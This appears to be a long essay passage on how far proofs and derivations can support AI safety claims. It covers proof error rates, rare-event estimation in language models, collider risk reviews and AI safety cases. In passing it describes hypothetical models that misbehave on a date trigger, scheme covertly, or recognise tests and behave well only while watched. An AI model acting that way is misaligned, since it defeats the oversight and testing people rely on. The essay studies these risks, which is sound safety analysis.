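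Practitioners mostly kept using Adam, which had owed little of its popularity to the false theorem. PyTorch, a popular software library for training networks, offers AMSGrad but leaves it off by default. This choice is defensible. With β = 0.999, a common choice, v barely changes during the cycle, and Adam moves about 0.52η in the right direction. Reddi and co-authors proved that every usual setting of Adam fails on some problem, but engineers have a fixed problem and adjust the setting to suit it. In 2022 Yushun Zhang and co-authors proved that, for a fixed problem, unmodified Adam gets close to a solution if β is near enough to 1.

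### How often published proofs are wrong

The published convergence proof for the Adam optimizer contained an error that went uncorrected for several years, and it is hard to say how unusual this is. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* points out that mathematics has little more than anecdotes about its error rate, whereas medicine and psychology have large literatures on theirs.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper, 54 percent of them in the mathematics. Most were minor, but depending on the venue, 24 to 36 percent of papers had at least one that might affect the results or how readers understand them. People agreed with 83 percent of the 316 flagged mistakes they checked. GPT-5 found only 60 percent of the errors planted as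 a test, so the true number of mistakes may be higher.

*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports rates from 3.6 to 13.6 percent across fields of mathematics, based on automated analysis of over 65,000 papers. The reliability of these figures depends on the accuracy of the software.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool, another AI checker, has examined drafts before submission. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that 35.4 percent of surveyed authors with theory in their papers said the tool had found a significant gap that took over an hour to fix. The survey had 869 responses from a programme that covered about 4,500 papers, so authors with something to report may be overrepresented. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) quotes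 one author whose proof was "entirely incorrect" because of a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months. Smaller slips were more typical, and *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) lists missing absolute value signs, inequalities pointing the wrong way and off-by-one counts.

Proof assistants give firmer evidence because they don't rely on a model's opinion. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translated the main theorems of 50 recent papers from this leading journal into Lean. Nine of the papers had slips in their statements, nearly all of them trivial. One theorem about polynomials was false for degree 2, and another needed a set to be non-empty. By October 2026, outside teams had submitted machine-checked proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected statements. Theorems in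 the best mathematics journals therefore seem to be essentially right, even if their printed wording is sometimes wrong.

Browning and colleagues made more mistakes in their translations than the papers contained. An AI audit found errors in 11 of their 50 translations, even after people had carefully reviewed them. Machine checking would not have caught these errors, because it rules out false steps in a proof but not a wrongly stated theorem. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), a system that translates theory papers in machine learning and other fields into Lean, prompts the author whenever a statement has more than one possible reading or a repair would substantially change a main result.

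Physics has had less of this scrutiny. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add a standard result to a library of machine-checked physics. The result, from a widely cited 2006 paper, states when the energy in a popular extension of the Standard Model of particle physics has a lower limit. The paper's main theorem is false because, in borderline cases, the energy can have a lower limit in each direction without having one that holds for all directions at once. Few later results depend on these cases, but nobody appears to have noticed the mistake in twenty years.

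### The parity of prime factors

Heuristic arguments have been checked mostly in number theory. Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives an example that adds up a score for every whole number up to N. The score is +1 if the number has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For instance, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so its score is −1.

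The heuristic treats each score as a fair coin toss, so the sum should be about √N in size. For N = 2³⁰, that is about 33,000 out of a billion numbers, so the share with an even count should be within about 0.0015 percentage points of one half. The Riemann hypothesis, whose proof the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, implies that this size is right, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of N.

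Some months earlier, Winer had made the overly strong claim that the hypothesis would also imply that the scores are independent. Doubling a number adds exactly one prime factor, so 2x always has the opposite score to x, and the scores can't be fully independent. The hypothesis also leaves open whether the scores of neighbouring numbers are correlated. The coin model gives the right size for the sum even though its main assumption is false. This is encouraging for heuristic estimates, but it also means that a correct estimate doesn't confirm the assumptions behind it.

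The coin model has also done better than extrapolation from data. In 1919 George Pólya noticed that the sum was never positive from 2 up to the largest number he had checked, and suggested that it never would be. A sum of fair coin tosses would eventually become positive, and the actual sum first does so at 906,150,257.

### Which results get checked

Parisi's formula and the perceptron's capacity are famous partly because mathematicians proved them, and mathematicians had reason to choose them. Simulations already supported Parisi's formula, and few people would spend years trying to prove a formula that looked doubtful. If physicists derived 1,000 formulas, of which 600 were right, and mathematicians picked the 20 with the best numerical support and proved them all, the physicists' method would have a perfect record among proved cases despite an overall error rate of 40 percent.

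Most replica calculations have never had such a check, and new ones keep appearing. For example, *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* (Winer and Hanin, 2025) uses the replica method to study which inputs give a random, infinitely wide network nearly its lowest possible output. The proofs for magnets and perceptrons make such a calculation more credible, but they don't show that its guess about the copies is right.

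Known errors are a selected sample too. Many people examined Adam's proof because they used Adam, and Regis and Chewi found the error in rod flow because they were still developing it. A wrong proof about an algorithm that nobody uses could stay in the literature indefinitely. Tooby-Smith's case is more worrying because Tooby-Smith chose a paper that was mathematical and seemed unlikely to contain a mistake. The paper was also one of the first in physics research that anyone had tried to formalize.

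## How much confidence a derivation can lend to a safety claim

A false theorem went unnoticed for twenty years in a widely cited physics paper, so anyone who relies on a derived safety figure has to allow for the chance that the derivation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to do this. A theorist who calculates the probability of a disaster really gives its probability on the condition that the argument is sound. The overall risk has two parts:

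risk = derived risk × chance that the argument is sound + risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed

Suppose a theorist derives a one in a million risk that an AI system will cause a catastrophe, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a million to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1 percent of 1 percent, or one in 10,000, which is nearly all of the total.

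| Derived risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |

Lowering the derived risk a thousandfold barely changes the overall risk, but finding and removing likely flaws in the argument lowers it nearly in proportion. The risk if the argument is flawed matters as much as the chance of a flaw, and it is usually the hardest number to estimate. For an AI system, it is whatever risk people saw before they had the argument, so someone who began with serious worries should use a high figure.

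Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The background theory may be wrong, the model built from it may leave out something important, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. They offer crude error rates. By one estimate, between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. From these rates, they suggest that a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable.

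These rates come mostly from medicine, and theorists may be more or less careful, but the argument doesn't need precise rates. If a derivation puts the risk at one in a million, but the risk would be 1 percent if the derivation were flawed, the chance of a flaw must be well below one in 10,000 before anyone can take the derived figure at face value. The error rates found in published mathematics and machine learning papers are far too high to justify assuming so small a chance for a single unchecked derivation.

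One objection is that the extra uncertainty could just as easily lower the estimated risk. Ord and colleagues reply that when a derived figure is extremely low, almost any other figure is higher. A more practical response is to look for a second argument. If two independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the second part of the risk falls to one in a million. But if half of each argument's chance of being flawed comes from a shared assumption, the chance that both are flawed is about 0.5 percent, and the second part falls only by about half.

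### What remains after a machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof nearly eliminates mistakes in calculation, but its assumptions may still not describe the system. Suppose a theorem completely rules out a catastrophe and the chance of a false step is one in a billion. If there is a 1 percent chance that the assumptions don't describe the system, and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if they don't, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, the same as for the unchecked derivation.

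Ord and colleagues mention a bug in Java's standard libraries that went unnoticed for nine years. It was in binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle. The program found the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum, but in a list of more than about a billion entries, the sum could exceed the largest number the program could store. Jon Bentley had published a proof of the same algorithm in a well-known programming book. The proof was valid, but it assumed that whole numbers have no upper limit, and the computer's did. Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. In 1993 a flaw in Intel's Pentium made 3 to 5 million processors give wrong answers to some divisions. A program proved correct on the assumption that division works would have gone wrong on them.

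People can often check assumptions like these. For Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, for example, an engineer can check that a program is single-threaded, and the manufacturer can test the processor against the model in the proofs. A proof is most useful in such cases because the remaining doubt is limited to a few statements that people can test separately. The assumptions behind a proof that an assistant never harms its users would be much harder to test.

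### Accurate averages and wrong tails

A derivation can also have a small flaw that hardly affects its typical predictions but makes the one that matters for safety badly wrong. In the worked example with 256 independent random signs, the sum divided by 16 exceeded 5 with probability 1.7 in 10 million. Suppose that once in 10,000 draws some hidden cause makes all 256 signs agree, with + and − equally likely. The sum divided by 16 is then 16 or −16.

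1. The variance becomes 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 16², or about 1.03, compared with 1 before.
2. Half of the draws in which the signs agree exceed 5. This adds 5 in 100,000 to the probability, making it about 300 times the value for independent signs.
3. In a thousand test draws, there is about a 90 percent chance that the signs never all agree, so the tests would probably show nothing unusual.

The independent model is still excellent by most standards. Every probability it gives is correct to within 0.01 percentage points, but that margin is far larger than the 0.000017 percent chance it gives of exceeding 5. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't help either, because it requires independence, and the true probability is now about 13 times its bound.

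The problem is also hard to find by measuring correlations. Any two signs now have a correlation of 0.0001, which would take around 100 million draws to detect in a single pair. Someone who knew all these correlations exactly, and treated the sum as Gaussian, would estimate the chance of exceeding 5 at about 4 in 10 million, which is still more than a hundred times too low.

The fourth cumulant, which reflects heavy tails, gives a much clearer warning because it jumps from almost zero to 6.4. But a sample without the rare event won't show the jump. An estimator would have to derive the jump from whatever makes the signs agree, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to automate this kind of reasoning with cumulant propagation.

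Wu and Hilton (2024) saw the same problem in small language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, they chose output tokens that a model produces between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4 billion inputs, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs. One simple method fitted a Gaussian to the difference between the target token's score and the highest score. It did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Hilton recalled in a talk that a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the score distribution didn't capture its tails.

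A better method splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, so 65,000 real cases yield about 4 billion artificial ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent, so the artificial cases can give a biased estimate. In the example with random signs, the correlations were almost undetectable, but the error was several hundredfold.

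Such small probabilities matter because, as Wu and Hilton note, people may run a model on many more inputs after release than during training, and an attacker can make a rare input common. Even without attackers, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail about 100 times a day if its failure rate were one in 10 million.

### Training against an estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants engineers to estimate a model's risk of failure and also train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. Wu and Hilton explain that if the estimate varies smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can lower it like any other loss. When the estimate comes from searching for inputs that trigger the failure, this is essentially adversarial training, which means training the model on inputs that make it misbehave. An estimate based on the model's internal structure could also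 reduce failures that nobody has managed to trigger.

This training can lower the estimate without lowering the risk. Suppose a company has 1,000 models, each with a true risk of one in 10,000. Its risk estimates are too high as often as they are too low, and their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a typical error of a factor of 10. If the company deploys the model with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 6 in 100 million, which is too low by a factor of around 1,700, because the company has selected the largest underestimate.

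In practice the models would differ in true risk, so the company would also tend to pick a safer one. But gradient descent adjusts billions of weights and can exploit an estimator's errors far more thoroughly than someone choosing from 1,000 models.

The Alignment Research Center's results on random networks are limited evidence for a safety claim. The center does not expect cumulant propagation to work for the worst possible weights, even in two-layer networks where only the second layer is trained. An estimator could be accurate on thousands of random networks and still fail on a network that training had optimized against the estimator.

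Statisticians know how to correct for selection when they test models on examples. With 10,000 new examples, picking the best of 1,000 models instead of testing a single one raises the margin of error only from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. ARC has considered a similar correction that would multiply the estimator's computation by the number of weights, but doesn't expect it to be feasible. It would prefer the explanation to include how training selected the weights, so that the estimator can account for the selection. ARC's plan requires an estimator that is robust to this kind of selection, but nobody has built one for trained networks of practical size.

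Proofs have a clear advantage when engineers train a network to tighten its own bounds. Interval bounds are valid for any weights, so tightening them strengthens what engineers can guarantee about the network's worst case. Training can still exploit anything the specification leaves out, but it can't exploit errors in the bound, because a proven bound has none.

### Bombs and colliders

Physicists have had to decide how far to trust derivations about catastrophes. In 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague at Los Alamos reported on whether a bomb's heat could ignite the atmosphere by starting nuclear reactions in the air's nitrogen that would then spread. They made assumptions that favoured ignition and found that the hot air would still lose energy faster than the reactions supplied it. At the worst point, the losses exceeded the gains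 by a factor of only about 1.6, but reaching the necessary temperature would have required bombs much larger than any then planned. They also identified another source of energy loss, but still recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, also at Los Alamos, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying physics but had left out reactions of lithium-7, which contributed much of the energy.

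The ignition report was more robust than the Bravo prediction because it needed only to show that one quantity was larger than another, using assumptions that deliberately overstated the danger, while the bomb designers had to predict the yield itself. But the Bravo prediction was wrong by a factor of two to four, and an error that large would have exceeded a safety margin of 1.6.

The safety reviews for particle colliders are the closest precedent for deriving a very small risk. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same form. Arnon Dar and two co-authors concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space without destroying stars.

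The argument that the collider is safe has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3 percent chance that at least one step is wrong, more than a million times the derived risk. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. They repaired the argument with data on when planets form, and put the risk at no more than one in a trillion per year. The conclusion still held, but people had relied on the flawed argument for the five years the collider had been running.

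Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano took a different approach in 2008, when they examined whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could create dangerous black holes. They gave three arguments:

1. Several physical theories predict that any such black hole would decay almost at once.
2. If black holes did not decay, they would probably stay electrically charged. Cosmic rays would then have created charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth's survival would be evidence of safety.
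3. If black holes were stable and neutral, those that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe.

Each argument covers cases in which the earlier ones fail, so together they are much stronger than any one alone. The 2008 study gives no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke elsewhere of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No one could be that sure an argument is sound. If the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall risk could be below 10⁻⁴⁰ only if the risk given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁶.

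Ord and colleagues concluded that the LHC needed further analysis. They took 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit, equivalent to a risk of about 1.5 in 10 million of killing everyone on Earth. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality is flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent to stay within that limit, and they knew of no good argument for a figure that low. They deny that the same reasoning forbids dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove is safe either. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, they argue, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel. This argument is persuasive for pencils but less helpful for colliders, because people will disagree about which collider dangers are plausible.

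### What each camp would use theory for

The case for proof is strongest when the property is narrow. A theorem that a program never misuses memory, or that no slight change to a certain image makes a classifier mislabel it, rules out one kind of failure and still holds after optimization. Such a theorem provides little evidence that the whole system is safe, but it leaves fewer cases for the rest of the safety argument to cover.

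Physics-style theorists mostly want to predict how behaviour changes with training, and when tests stop being informative. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares present-day AI with early steam power. After a steamboat's boiler exploded in Norwich in 1817, killing ten people, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Physicists worked out the theory of heat engines over the following decades. Hoogland likens current evaluations of dangerous capabilities to pressure tests, and argues that evaluations won't be enough on their own. Two models can behave identically on all the training data and differently after release.

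Singular learning theory offers an example of what such a theory might predict. It says that Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest value of

m × loss + λ log m

where m is the number of training examples and λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose a simple solution has a λ lower by 10, while a complex one has a loss lower by 0.001. The simple solution wins until there are about 117,000 examples, and then the complex one takes over abruptly. Tests of a model trained on 50,000 examples would describe the simple solution and give no hint of the change. An evaluator who knew the theory would repeat the tests after the predicted switch.

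Nobody can yet make this prediction for a language model. It would require knowing the solutions in advance, and researchers still dispute how accurate the theory is in practice. Hoogland's history could also support the opposite conclusion, because the committee recommended its practical safety measures long before anyone had the theory. Still, knowing when to repeat a test would be useful even if the theory could not certify a model as safe.

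Heuristic estimates are meant for failures that nobody can trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled 256-bit summary of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate. It is 2⁻²⁵⁶ if hashes behave like random numbers.

Hilton described how this might work for a model that misbehaves once it believes the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice a wrong detail, such as the name of the president. They could instead fill in the doubtful details at random. One of the possible combinations might convince the model, though the testers wouldn't know which. An estimator applied to the model's internals might reveal that the model would misbehave if three separate checks all passed, and engineers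 could then train that behaviour away. This use is the most ambitious of the three and the least developed.

### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems, and AI companies have begun to experiment with them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied how to assign a degree of confidence to a safety case.

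Barrett and colleagues separate the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it, as Ord and colleagues do. For example, a forecaster may predict sun for tomorrow and also know that such forecasts are right 95 percent of the time. Barrett and colleagues apply the distinction to part of an argument that an AI model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. This part claims that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depends on several smaller claims, and they assign illustrative confidences of 60, 90 and 80 percent to three of them.

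Multiplying these figures gives 43 percent, a heuristic estimate that assumes the claims are independent. Adding up the doubts (40, 10 and 20 percent) and subtracting the total from 100 percent gives a proved lower bound of 30 percent, which holds whether or not the claims are independent.

By either method, 95 percent confidence in the whole seven-component fragment requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future, and they expect a complete safety case to be harder still. Even 95 percent confidence is low for a catastrophic risk. Under the rule of Ord and colleagues, a 5 percent chance that the argument fails, with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if it does, adds 1 in 2,000 to the total risk.

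Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues used, allows a safety case to cite a "theory", a reusable argument about why some technique works. A reviewer then checks whether the theory's conditions hold in the case at hand. A theorem or derivation about training could serve as such a theory.

Barrett also led an outside review of one of the most detailed public safety cases for an AI model, Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers skipped the check of outside theories because the safety case cited none. However, the safety case did rely on an informal theory that a model could cause severe harm only if it were both very good at stealth and somewhat aware of its situation.

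The reviewers found counterexamples to this theory, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The reviewers also judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

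DeepMind had not stated its overall confidence in its safety case. The reviewers declined to publish their own estimates because the necessary judgments were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to release the model.

Other work on safety cases has made no more progress in measuring how much confidence to place in theory. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) comes closest to using theory. It proposes training AI systems by having them argue against each other, and it relies on an "asymptotic guarantee", an argument that a system which performs well enough in training must be approximately aligned. It states that a strong argument of this kind isn't possible yet, but that several independent arguments might together make a decent case even if each has flaws. *Understanding as an Explicit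 and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops an example case for a fictional company, but describes it as too immature for confidence figures.

Anthropic's published risk assessments rely on tests, monitoring and experience. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that a deployed model would contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases its case partly on good experience with earlier models and the difficulty of deliberately producing subtly misaligned ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August, the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations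 to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

No leading laboratory appears to have published a safety assessment that rests on a theorem or derivation about a trained network. The April assessment combines a judgment about whether the model would attempt something harmful with a judgment about whether the attempt would succeed. Both draw on tests of the model's ability to act covertly. If those tests underestimated that ability, both judgments would be too optimistic, so together they offer less protection than independent judgments would. Anthropic acknowledges the related weakness that its reasoning from earlier models carries less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was larger than usual.

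Stating the risk in words avoids false precision, but then nobody can check the rating against a limit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Standards for aircraft and car makers specify how much assurance each level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that no such standard existed for the most advanced AI.

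### Theory compared with tests alone

If N random tests show no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million tests without a failure, and for one in a billion it would need about 3 billion. This bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

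A derivation with no tests behind it does no better than the chance of a flaw allows, but the two can be combined. Suppose again that a derivation gives a risk of one in a million and has a 1 percent chance of being flawed. If the system also passes 3,000 random tests, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, even if the derivation is wrong. Using that limit as the risk given a flaw, the overall risk is about

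one in a million + 1% × one in 1,000 = 11 in a million

or one in 90,000. Tests alone would need about 270,000 clean runs to support the same figure. The derivation doesn't have to be nearly certain to be useful, since even a 99 percent reliable one can reduce the testing required by a factor of 90.

The calculation is rough, because a 95 percent confidence limit is not quite the same as a risk. It also assumes that the tests remain informative when the derivation fails. That is plausible if the failure comes from a dropped term or a calculation error, which would not change how the system responds to tests, but not if the model can recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Clean runs from such a model, whether 3,000 or 3 million, would put no upper limit on the risk in real use.
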